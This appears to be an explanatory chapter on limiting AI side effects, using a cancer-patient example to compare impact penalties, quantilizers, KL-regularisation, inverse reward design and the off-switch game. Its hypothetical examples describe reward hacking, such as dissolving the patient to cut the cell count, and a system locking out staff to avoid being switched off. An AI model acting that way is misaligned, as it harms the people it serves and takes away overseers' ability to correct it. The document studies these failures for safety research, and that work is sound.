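Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that every impact penalty contains. One is the baseline and the other is the measure of deviation from it. At each step the system receives

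r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task, s the actual state, s' the baseline state and d the deviation. The weight β plays the part of μ.

The simplest baseline is the state at the start. It works surprisingly well in the patient's case. She is alive at the start, so R is the chance that she dies within the year. The penalty therefore has the same effect as the weight on survival, with the same threshold of about 2.1.

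However, this baseline also leads the system to preserve everything else, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. In their example, a system in a conveyor-belt restaurant takes a dish of sushi off the belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it. A hospital system would have a similar reason to stop other patients from going home. Medicine consists largely of interfering with natural processes, so the designer wants the system to interfere with the tumour but not with other patients' discharge, and no baseline is enough by itself to distinguish the two.

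A baseline of permanent inaction, close to Armstrong and Levinstein's, removes the incentive to interfere but brings back offsetting. In another toy environment, the system earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that is carrying it to destruction. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline and the system is penalised for departing from that outcome.

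Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid both problems with the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the system has already done. Each change therefore counts only once. After the system has cured a patient, she is well in the baseline too, so killing her to restore the death rate counts as a new and serious change.

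A comparison at the very next moment misses delayed effects. A patient who has just swallowed a slow poison looks the same as one who has not. The repair is an *inaction rollout*, which follows both branches forward on the assumption that the system does nothing more. Turner and colleagues compare the two branches at one later time. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later times:

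RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k V(s_k)

Here s_k is the state after k further steps of inaction, V is whatever value the designers track, and γ is again the discount factor.

Even so, "doing nothing" can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a car on a winding road. The car crashes if the driver does nothing, so a system driving it is not penalised for spilling coffee in it. The same problem arises with a surgical robot halfway through an operation. If it stops, the patient may bleed to death, so very little that the robot does to her will count as harm by comparison.

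Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about where the good features of the world come from. Designers who use the starting state assume that the world is already well arranged, and those who use inaction assume that it will become well arranged if left alone. Those who use the stepwise baseline assume that other processes, including people, keep rearranging the world in response to what the system does. None of these assumptions fits a cancer patient's body well, since it is unhealthy at the start and unlikely to recover if left alone.

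When the AI chooses only once among the six plans, the stepwise baseline and the never-switched-on baseline are both the untreated patient. Choosing one over the other therefore leaves the table unchanged, and only a different measure of deviation can change the result.

### Counting only what is lost

An obvious measure is whether the system can still get back to the baseline. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γ_r^n, where n is the number of steps the system needs to get from state x to state y. A discount γ_r below 1 makes distant states count as harder to reach, while with γ_r = 1 the measure is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty would be 1 − reach(s, s'). Krakovna and colleagues object that any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so a system that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Surgery to remove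 a tumour is also irreversible, so it would incur the same penalty as the acid.

Their replacement, *relative reachability*, looks at every possible state s and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) Σ over s of max(reach(s'_t, s) − reach(s_t, s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. The maximum with zero means that only losses count, so the system pays nothing for making new states reachable. A later method, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), likewise uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only negative changes.

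Even the crudest version of this idea helps the cancer patient. Let R be the survival she loses relative to plan A, with gains counting as zero. B, C, D and F all improve on 20%, so they incur no penalty. E loses 0.20 and scores −0.2μ, while D scores −2.004 whatever μ is. D therefore beats E once μ exceeds about 10, and raising μ further never makes the system choose inaction again.

This penalty still doesn't rule out plan F. F counts as keeping the patient alive, so it incurs no penalty, scores 0 and beats D at every μ. To exclude it, the designers have to count the patient's own abilities. Suppose they list things that an untreated survivor could still do, such as walking, eating and talking, and let R be her average loss across the list. After F she can do none of them, so F loses 0.20, as E does, and D beats both when μ is above about 10.

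The threshold of 10 depends on how ill the patient is. If her chance of surviving untreated is p, μ has to exceed 2.004/p, which is about 100 when p is 2%. If she is certain to die without treatment, no μ is high enough, because she would be dead a year later even without E. The penalty therefore gives the least protection to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to receive an experimental treatment.

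Full relative reachability does better here because it measures what the system *could* still bring about. A system that does nothing today can give her the drug tomorrow, so a 95% chance of survival remains within reach (leaving F aside). Plan E destroys that chance, which plan D preserves, so the loss from E is 0.95 however poor her prospects without treatment. D is therefore preferred when μ is above about 2.1. But the designers have to compare the two branches early enough. If they wait a year, most untreated patients will have died, and no drug can bring them back in either branch.

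A reachability penalty doesn't properly account for harm that the system can undo. Without discounting, it penalises only irreversible changes, so a system could keep the patient under anaesthetic for months without penalty as long as it could still wake her. Discounting adds a penalty for the delay in reaching states where she is awake, but that penalty depends on the discount rate, not on what those months were worth to her.

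### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on, which need not resemble anything that people want. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the system could still collect if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. Write ∅ for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

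Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R now stands for the stated reward, and λ replaces μ. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The method is called *attainable utility preservation*, and relative reachability is close to the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state.

The argument for penalising change is that goals overlap. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and breaking factory equipment interferes with making every product that the equipment could have made. An action that damages many arbitrary goals therefore probably damages the right one too, even if nobody has written the right one down. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough in small grid worlds. Dissolving a patient interferes with every goal that involves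 her, and removing her organs interferes with most of them, so designers don't need to think of specific goals such as walking, eating and talking in advance.

The absolute value in the penalty means that gains count as well as losses, which is what ruined plan D in the first table. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in power because the designers must remain able to correct the system, even though this looks perverse. Suppose the system predicts that staff will switch it off tonight if it does nothing. Locking them out would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

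How this rule affects the patient depends on timing. If the drug will still be available tomorrow, giving it today leaves the best chance of survival the system can achieve at 95%. D incurs no penalty on that goal and E incurs 0.95. If the drug works only today, the best plan left for tomorrow is standard chemotherapy at 70%, so D counts as a gain of 0.25 and E as a loss of 0.70. If this is the only auxiliary goal, and μ multiplies the unscaled change, the system picks D for μ between about 4.5 and 20 and standard chemotherapy above that. Unlike the first table, this case has a safe range, but a designer who set μ above it to be extra careful would get standard chemotherapy instead of D. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that penalising every difference hampers desirable change more than penalising only losses does.

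A heavy penalty weight, λ, can also stop the system from finishing its task. In most of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the system earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The system can attain nothing more after that, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the system never goes to the goal.

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the *system* could do, so a patient's own freedom counts only insofar as it affects that. A ward where the system could give her anything she wanted but gives her nothing scores just as well as one where she gets what she wants.

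### Why keeping options open might be right

Turner and colleagues introduced their penalty by describing a designer who repeatedly corrects a system's reward. The system optimises the reward, and the designer sees the result and writes a better one. The system should therefore avoid doing anything that would make the better reward useless.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this story into a decision problem. The system starts with only a probability distribution over the true reward R. At some later step, which it cannot predict or influence, a person reveals R, and the system then acts optimally for it. They prove that the best policy before that step balances the average reward the system collects while waiting against its ability to score well on whichever reward is eventually revealed.

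If the person has the same probability p of speaking up at every step, the system can follow an ordinary reward function in the meantime:

R̄(s_i) − (p/(1 − p)) × E[V_R(s_i^∅) − V_R(s_i)]

R̄ is the average of the rewards the designer might have meant. V_R(s) is the most reward the system can collect from state s if R turns out to be the true reward, and s_i^∅ is the state it would be in had it followed a fixed do-nothing policy from the start. The term in brackets is the ability to collect reward that the system has lost by acting. A system following this rule must also discount the future more steeply, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ.

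In the formula, the penalty weight depends on how soon the system expects its objective to be corrected. If it expects a correction after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. If it expects one after two steps, the weight is 1. On a ward where the doctors review the objective every morning, the system has good reason to keep the patient alive, because nearly any objective they might give it next would require a living patient. If no correction will ever come, keeping options open has no value and the system should maximise R̄ alone.

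Everything then depends on R̄, which attainable utility preservation replaces with the stated reward. If the stated reward is the cell count and nobody is coming back, plan E is the best choice under this account. The average of what the designers *might* have meant would include survival, since hardly anyone who asks for fewer cancer cells wants the patient to die, but working out that average is a different problem from measuring impact.

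Unlike the absolute value in the earlier method, the bracket in the formula also credits gains. The authors warn that crediting gains is a bad idea in some environments, since a system trying to keep its options open may prevent people from correcting it. They did not derive any existing penalty as an exact solution of their decision problem. They say that the choice of baseline, and of whether to count gains, "remains more of an art than a science". They also note that a formula for the right trade-off does not show how to train a system to care about it.

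### Setting the weight, and what the baseline is worth

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ. They let experience choose it. After each decision the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers will accept, and η is a step size. With α at 5%, one bad outcome raises the weight by as much as nineteen good ones lower it. The rule resembles the Lagrange multiplier of a constrained problem, and it has been proved to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes from exceeding α, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

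The proof assumes that a large enough weight makes the system safe, because the system then falls back on the baseline action. In a cancer ward the baseline is no treatment, and four in five untreated patients die. If a death counts as a loss, no weight can bring the rate down to 5%. If only deaths that the system causes count, the guarantee may hold, but somebody has to decide which deaths those are. With the penalty in the first table, adjusting the weight could only switch the system between leaving patients untreated and dissolving them.

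In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single trade-off with a strict order of priorities. The system must first defer to people, then keep its off switch working, then tell the truth, then keep its impact low, and only then do its task. The task reward is bounded, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, so a finite gap between the weights is enough to prevent any amount of task reward from outweighing a violation of a higher priority.

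His impact term also extends attainable utility preservation to systems that cannot see the whole state of the world. With auxiliary utilities u_1 to u_k, it is

(1/k) Σ |E_b[u_i] − E_b'[u_i]|

where b is the system's belief about the present state and b' its belief after it has acted. This responds to a common complaint. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the system to observe the state, and an agent in the open world cannot do that. Krakovna and colleagues had already conceded that exact relative reachability is unworkable beyond grid worlds, since it compares every pair of states. Beliefs remove the need to see everything, although the system still has to predict how its actions will change them.

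Ranking low impact strictly above the task works only as well as the impact measure. If the measure is change in survival, this ranking is like setting μ above 50, and the system leaves the patient untreated. Nayebi's full design also relies on a person, because it ranks deference first and the system waits for permission to act. His proof that people benefit on average assumes that the overseer switches the system off whenever that would be better for them. On a ward, the doctor would have to recognise plans E and F from whatever the system has told her.

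The untreated patient's condition is a bad state to stay close to, but it is a reasonable minimum standard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the no-agent baseline as such a minimum. Their *baseline value* is the value, by the designer's true preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and they call anything below it detrimental. Judged by survival alone, this sorts the medical plans correctly, since B, C and D are better than A, and E is worse. The standard allows any change to the patient's condition, however large, provided that it is for the better. But the definition requires the designer's true preferences, so it can be used to prove theorems about misaligned systems, but a designer could not install it as a penalty.

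An outcome can fall below the baseline without being a disaster, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad an outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add an *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as matter in an arbitrary arrangement. They use this instead of the value of the worst possible case because only a malicious agent would aim for the worst case. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the environment contains only the patient's body, an arbitrary arrangement of its matter is almost certainly a dead body, so plan E falls all the way to the orthogonal value.

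## Limiting how hard the system optimises

An impact penalty changes what the system optimises, but not how hard it searches. A system that minimises its measured impact will tend to find flaws in the measure, like the system that killed patients to keep a ward's survival rate unchanged. *Mild optimization*, an article about systems that stop once a task is done well enough, therefore treats a gentler search as a complement to low impact.

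Optimising less hard might also make a flawed goal safe without adding a penalty, since reducing the cell count goes badly wrong only at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more general reason for hope, which is that the different kinds of Goodhart effect tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation.

Designers cannot get this protection just by giving the system less computing time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that weaker optimisation is worth the loss in performance. It traces the idea to an intuition that harmful shortcuts take more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour does. In the cancer example, the harmful shortcut is easier to find. Anyone can think of acid, but a selective drug takes years of research, so a system that searches only briefly might find E and never reach D. Designers instead need to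 limit how far the system departs from ordinary practice.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. The hospital might ask for fewer than 1,000 cancer cells. D, E and F all meet that standard, so the system no longer prefers dissolving the patient to curing her, but it has no reason to prefer the cure either. Loosening the standard to fewer than a hundred million cells doesn't help, because B and C then pass as well, and E and F still pass because they leave none.

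How the designers write the standard also matters. Suppose the system earns 1 point if the count is below 1,000 and 0 otherwise, and maximises its expected points. *Mild optimization* points out that such a system still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it would still choose E or F over any drug that can fail. The designers could instead let it carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The system may then stop at D, but this rule doesn't require it to.

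A satisficer might also build a maximiser, since a maximiser would very probably meet the satisficer's standard. One reader in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considered this the real problem, because the maximiser may keep gathering resources after the satisficer's goal is met. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that goes further and looks for designs that have no utility function.

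The system needs a rule for choosing among the plans that pass the threshold. Suppose it chooses each plan with a probability proportional to how often clinicians would propose it. If they would propose D, the drug, for 5% of patients and E and F for 0.05% each, the system chooses D 98% of the time.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a general method called the *quantilizer*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), presents it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer works in four steps.

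1. The designers choose a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under a source they trust.
2. The system ranks the actions by its objective.
3. Starting from the top of the ranking, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and discards the rest.
4. It picks at random from what it has kept, in proportion to the base probabilities.

For the ward, let the base distribution be the plans that clinicians would propose: A for 10% of patients, B for 64.9%, C for 20%, D for 5%, and E and F for 0.05% each. The last two figures are far too high for real clinicians, but they make the arithmetic easier to follow. At q = 5%, E and F account for the first 0.1 percentage points and D for the other 4.9. Dividing by 5% gives D a probability of 98% and E and F 1% each.

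| q | Chance of D | Chance of A, B or C | Chance of E or F | Patients alive after a year (F counted as a death) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copy the clinicians) | 5% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 50% | 10% | 89.8% | 0.2% | 64% |
| 25% | 20% | 79.6% | 0.4% | 59% |
| 5% | 98% | 0% | 2% | 93% |
| 1% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The best q is about 5% only because clinicians propose the cure for about 5% of patients. A designer who didn't know that figure could easily pick a worse value. At 25%, the quantilizer does worse than the clinicians it draws on, because it replaces standard chemotherapy with very intensive chemotherapy, which is deadlier.

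Taylor's guarantee concerns how much worse things can get. Let base(p) be the probability that a clinician proposes plan p, and quant(p) the probability that the quantilizer carries it out. The quantilizer discards some plans and divides the probability of what remains by q, so for every plan

quant(p) ≤ base(p)/q

Now let h(p) be any measure of harm that is never negative. If we multiply both sides by h(p) and add up over all the plans, we get

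Σ quant(p) h(p) ≤ (1/q) × Σ base(p) h(p)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the clinicians' expected harm. The method is attractive because the designers don't have to specify h. If h is 1 for E and F and 0 for the other plans, the clinicians' expected harm is 0.1%, and at q = 5% the bound is twenty times that, or 2%. The quantilizer's expected harm equals the bound in this case because both harmful plans rank above all the others.

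Taylor also showed that no other method scores better under the same limit. If the limit has to hold for every possible h, including a harm that only one plan causes, the system cannot choose any plan more than 1/q times as often as the clinicians do. A quantilizer gets the best score possible under that cap by giving the top-ranked plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next plan, and so on until the probability runs out.

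The cap also applies to delegation. If clinicians hardly ever hand a patient's care to a powerful maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so, whereas a satisficer might do it every time.

The bound is only informative about rare harms. If h counts every death within a year, 38% of the clinicians' patients already die, and twenty times 38% is more than 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which may well be true of cancer treatment.

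Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee is worth having. Carey splits an action's true value into the stated objective and a hidden remainder, and assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden part can only subtract value, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its stated score minus k/q, and for a suitable q no other strategy has a better guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that the system must not reduce the frequency of large benefits nobody has noticed. For example, long courses of chemotherapy might give nurses time to catch other illnesses, and if the system switched to the drug, the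 objective would not measure the loss of that benefit.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a pure optimiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the pure optimisers in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 1% also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, so the abstract's claim that they outperform the baselines is too strong.

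### New cures, repeated choices and the source of the base

Quantilizers help little when clinicians would hardly ever propose the cure. Suppose they propose D for 0.01% of patients instead of 5%. E and F rank above D and together are ten times as probable, so D's share never exceeds about 9%, and the q that achieves this gives E and F the other 91%. No choice of q can make a cure more likely, relative to the shortcuts that rank above it, than it is in the clinicians' own proposals. A quantilizer built on the surgeons' records would never use the laser or the acid, because both have a base probability of zero.

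Risk also builds up over repeated choices. If each plan has a 2% chance of being lethal or ruinous, the chance of at least one such plan in a hundred patients is 87%. Several choices for the same patient can be worse. Suppose a course of chemotherapy has ten doses, and clinicians make each one standard or high with equal probability. A single high dose does no lasting harm, but ten in a row are fatal. Clinicians would give ten high doses in one course out of 1,024. High doses kill more cancer cells, so a system that quantilizes each dose separately at q = 50% always chooses the high dose, and every patient dies. The bound allows expected harm to double at each dose, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If the system instead ranks whole courses and picks from the best half, the fatal course has a probability of at most 2 in 1,024.

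The base distribution has to be safe. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody has checked each apple. But if the designers gave all six plans equal probability, a quantilizer with q = 50% would choose E or F two-thirds of the time. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from.

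Real clinicians would be a far better source of proposals than the invented ones. If they proposed E or F for one patient in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 5% would choose one of them for one patient in fifty million. Designers could approximate the quantilizer by drawing 2,000 proposals from a model of clinicians, ranking them and picking at random from the best 100. When good plans are rare, the system has to draw a great many proposals to find one. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation.

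### Staying close to a reference policy

A related method lets the system choose any mixture of plans but subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference policy. Developers do this when they train language models on human feedback. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ π(p) log(π(p)/base(p))

Here π(p) is the probability that the system chooses plan p, and the reference is again the clinicians' distribution. If the system maximises its average score minus β × KL, the best π(p) is proportional to base(p) × e^(u(p)/β), where u is the cell score −log10(N + 1) from earlier. At β = 1, the system gives the drug to 70% of patients, chemotherapy to 20%, and E or F to 10%. At β = 2, the share given E or F falls to about 2%, but the share given the drug also falls, to 33%. The quantilizer with the same 2% risk of choosing E or F gives the drug to 98%.

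A seemingly similar rule adds a multiple of log(base(p)) to each plan's score and picks the plan with the highest total. *When to use quantilization* warns that this can lead to unlimited hidden losses, because the system always takes the same action. If a dose can take any value, clinicians almost never choose any particular one, so a system that always chooses the same dose departs enormously from what they do. A quantilizer instead spreads its choice over a range of doses.

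Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different divergence. Their premise is that designers pick a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in the behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy would. The ward fits this definition. Under the clinicians' distribution, the correlation between the cell score and survival is 0.53, counting F as a death, and optimising the cell score lowers survival from 62% to 0%.

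They prove that for any policy that never does what the reference policy never does,

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under it. The χ² in the last term is the *chi-squared divergence*, Σ π(p)²/base(p) − 1. Designers can't measure the left side, so they have the system maximise the right side, which amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty of σ_proxy √(1 − r²) × √χ². The penalty shrinks as the correlation improves. If the right side is above zero, the true reward has gone up.

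Chi-squared penalises rare actions much more heavily than KL does. A system that always chose the drug would have a KL divergence of 3.0 and a √χ² of 4.4, while one that always dissolved the patient would have a KL divergence of 7.6 and a √χ² of 44.7.

On the six plans, the rule gives 49% of patients standard chemotherapy, 35% very intensive chemotherapy and 16% the drug, while 0.4% get E or F. Survival rises from 62% to 67%, and the theorem guarantees at least 65%. The gain is small, given that giving every patient the drug would save 95%. The theorem must hold for any hidden goal with the same correlation, including goals that the drug serves badly.

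For treatments with several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. The usual penalty compares only the actions taken in each situation. They prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In their simulated insulin dosing, doses only slightly below normal take blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a single choice, such as the one among the six plans, the two comparisons are the same.

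Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. They treat every reward function with the given correlation as possible, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. With x as the policy's gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, the system maximises

r x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²)

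Subtracting x² removes the part of the divergence that the proxy accounts for. On the ward, the system now gives the drug to 12% of patients and E or F to 0.3%. Survival is again about 67%, but the method now guarantees all of it. The guarantee still depends on r, which the designers have to estimate or assume.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL penalties can also fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no more good than the reference policy. Such a policy can copy the reference nearly all the time and occasionally take an action whose reward is far too high, which barely changes the KL divergence. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works. This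 particular failure cannot happen on the ward, because the cell score never exceeds zero.

### When the reference is a learned model

A hospital would probably have to train a model to imitate its clinicians, and the penalty would then keep the system close to the model rather than to the clinicians. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can weaken the protection. Suppose the clinicians would never dissolve a patient, but the model gives doing so a small probability because it cannot rule out the possibility. A system that copies the model exactly then has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the clinicians.

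Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which assigns weight to every computable explanation of the records, with more for simpler ones. One explanation is that clinicians treat patients normally until some unprecedented event, then minimise cancer cells by any means. The records contain no evidence against this, because the event has not happened yet. If this change of behaviour takes n extra bits to describe, the imitator must give the altered explanation at least 2^−n times the weight of the original. Once the event occurs, a system can therefore pursue its objective almost without restraint while adding only about n bits of KL divergence from the imitator, even if no clinician would ever behave that way.

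The theorem gives the same limit however many records the imitator has seen, except that more records leave fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe limit extraordinarily slowly. Real models only approximate the ideal imitator, but a small experiment with a language model produced results that were bad but not catastrophic, and consistent with most of the argument.

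Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". Their imitator would ask for help when it was uncertain what the people it copies would do. The ward's system would call a doctor instead of guessing when it faced a situation that no record covers. They have not been able to test this, because the imitator would take too much computation to run and nobody yet has a good approximation.

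## Inferring the goal behind the instruction

Cohen and colleagues would have a system ask for help when it does not know what people would do. Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked together at Berkeley, start instead from uncertainty about what people want. They think the system should aim at whatever the people it works for want, and treat "reduce the number of cancer cells" as evidence about that rather than as its final aim.

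How strong this evidence is depends on which plans the designer was considering when she wrote the instruction. Suppose she was thinking of plans A to D, where choosing by cell count already leads to the drug. Then she had no reason to mention survival, so her instruction is a good guide for choosing among ordinary treatments but a very poor one for deciding whether to use acid.

### Inverse reward design

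Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that a designer is more likely to write down an objective the better it works, by her own true goal, in the situations she is designing for:

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β V(r̃; r*))

Here r̃ is the objective she writes and r* is her true goal. V is the value, judged by r*, of what a system following r̃ would do in those situations, and β measures how good she is at choosing objectives. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer r* from r̃. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that r̃ and r* need not be equally complex, so a designer whose form has room for only one number may still have a complicated goal.

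Take two candidates for the true goal:

r1(p) = −log10(N(p) + 1)

r2(p) = r1(p) + 15 × survival(p)

Both r1 and r2 rank D first among A to D. A third candidate might be that the designer wanted the patient to have no treatment, with any treatment counting as a loss of 8 points. Assume she could have written down any of the three, and β is 1. If her true goal was r1 or r2, she would write r1 about half the time, because both lead to the same drug. If she wanted no treatment, she would write r1 about one time in 3,000. Her instruction therefore nearly rules out the third candidate but doesn't change how probable r1 and r2 are relative to each other.

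The system must now act without knowing which of the two candidates is right. A cautious rule is to give each plan the lower of the two candidates' scores. The scores in the table are relative to plan B, standard chemotherapy.

| Plan | Gain over B by r1 | Gain over B by r2 | The worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
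| E | 7.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 7.0 | 11.5 | 7.0 |

The system prefers D to E, although the designer never mentioned survival. It only has to consider it possible that she cares.

Without the comparison with B, the system would dissolve the patient (E), because D's worse raw score is −2.0 and E's is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that worst-case planning needs a reference point because rewards have no natural zero. If the reference is the untreated patient, D beats E by only 8 to 7, and for the patient who is allergic to the drug, E beats very intensive chemotherapy by 7 to 5. If the reference is standard chemotherapy, the allergic patient gets standard chemotherapy. In their tests, the best of three reference points was the average behaviour that the stated objective had produced in training, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

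The system could instead average the candidates. If it gives r2 a probability of p, the average is r1 + 15p × survival, which is the earlier weighted objective with w = 15p. D scores higher than E once p exceeds about 14%, but the allergic patient is safe only if p exceeds 67%. Averaging also discards the system's uncertainty.

Neither rule stops F. F scores higher than the drug under both candidates, because neither includes the patient's ability to live a life, and the system cannot be cautious about something it does not consider possible. A third candidate, r3, could replace "survival" in r2 with "survival in a state where she can live her life". With r3 included, F's score falls to −3.5 and D scores highest. Adding r3 is easier than writing a correct objective, because r3 doesn't have to be right or even very probable, but somebody still has to think of it.

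Adding candidates can also make the system too cautious. If one of them subtracts 20 points for any new drug, D's score drops to −15 and the system goes back to standard chemotherapy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit the same weakness in their cautious robot, which would avoid lava but also an unexpected pot of gold.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes an experiment in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer trained a robot on maps of dirt and grass, rewarding it for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer did not anticipate. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design went around it, because any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, and the robot planned for the worst case. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed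 in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot using inverse reward design headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

In those versions the robot had a ready-made signal for lava. The harder versions gave it only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still helped, but much less when the designer had defined the reward through a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. That classifier could label lava as the target before the robot could register any uncertainty about it. A hospital system whose records have a single box for "alive" has a similar problem with F.

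### Assistance games and the price of a question

A written instruction is only one kind of evidence of what a person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined the *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the person's action a^H, the robot's action a^R and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both know which values are possible and how probable each is. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so neither has to be added as a separate goal. The robot may have to infer the true reward from what the person does, unlike in the delayed-specification model, where the person eventually announces it.

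A doctor's routine choices can be evidence of her goal. Suppose she gives the allergic patient standard chemotherapy rather than the very intensive kind. Standard chemotherapy scores 2 points lower than the intensive kind under r1 and 1 point higher under r2. If the system assumes that she picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(its value), the probability of this choice is 12% under r1 and 73% under r2. Starting from even odds between r1 and r2, the system would now assign r2 a probability of 86%, and a second such choice would raise it to 97%.

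The system can also put a plan to her before carrying it out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when this pays. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it. Let U be the value of the plan to the person, with 0 for switching off. If she always decides correctly, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

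Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad.

Suppose the system is considering dissolving the allergic patient, and doctors will give her standard chemotherapy if someone switches it off. U is 7 if r1 is the true goal and −3.5 if r2 is. At even odds, acting without asking the doctor yields 1.75 points on average. Asking first yields 3.5, because the doctor lets the plan go ahead only if r1 is the true goal. No real doctor has r1 as her goal, but the system hasn't ruled it out. Asking is therefore better if the delay loses fewer than 1.75 points. If the system assigns r1 a 95% probability, asking gains only 0.175 points before subtracting any loss from the delay.

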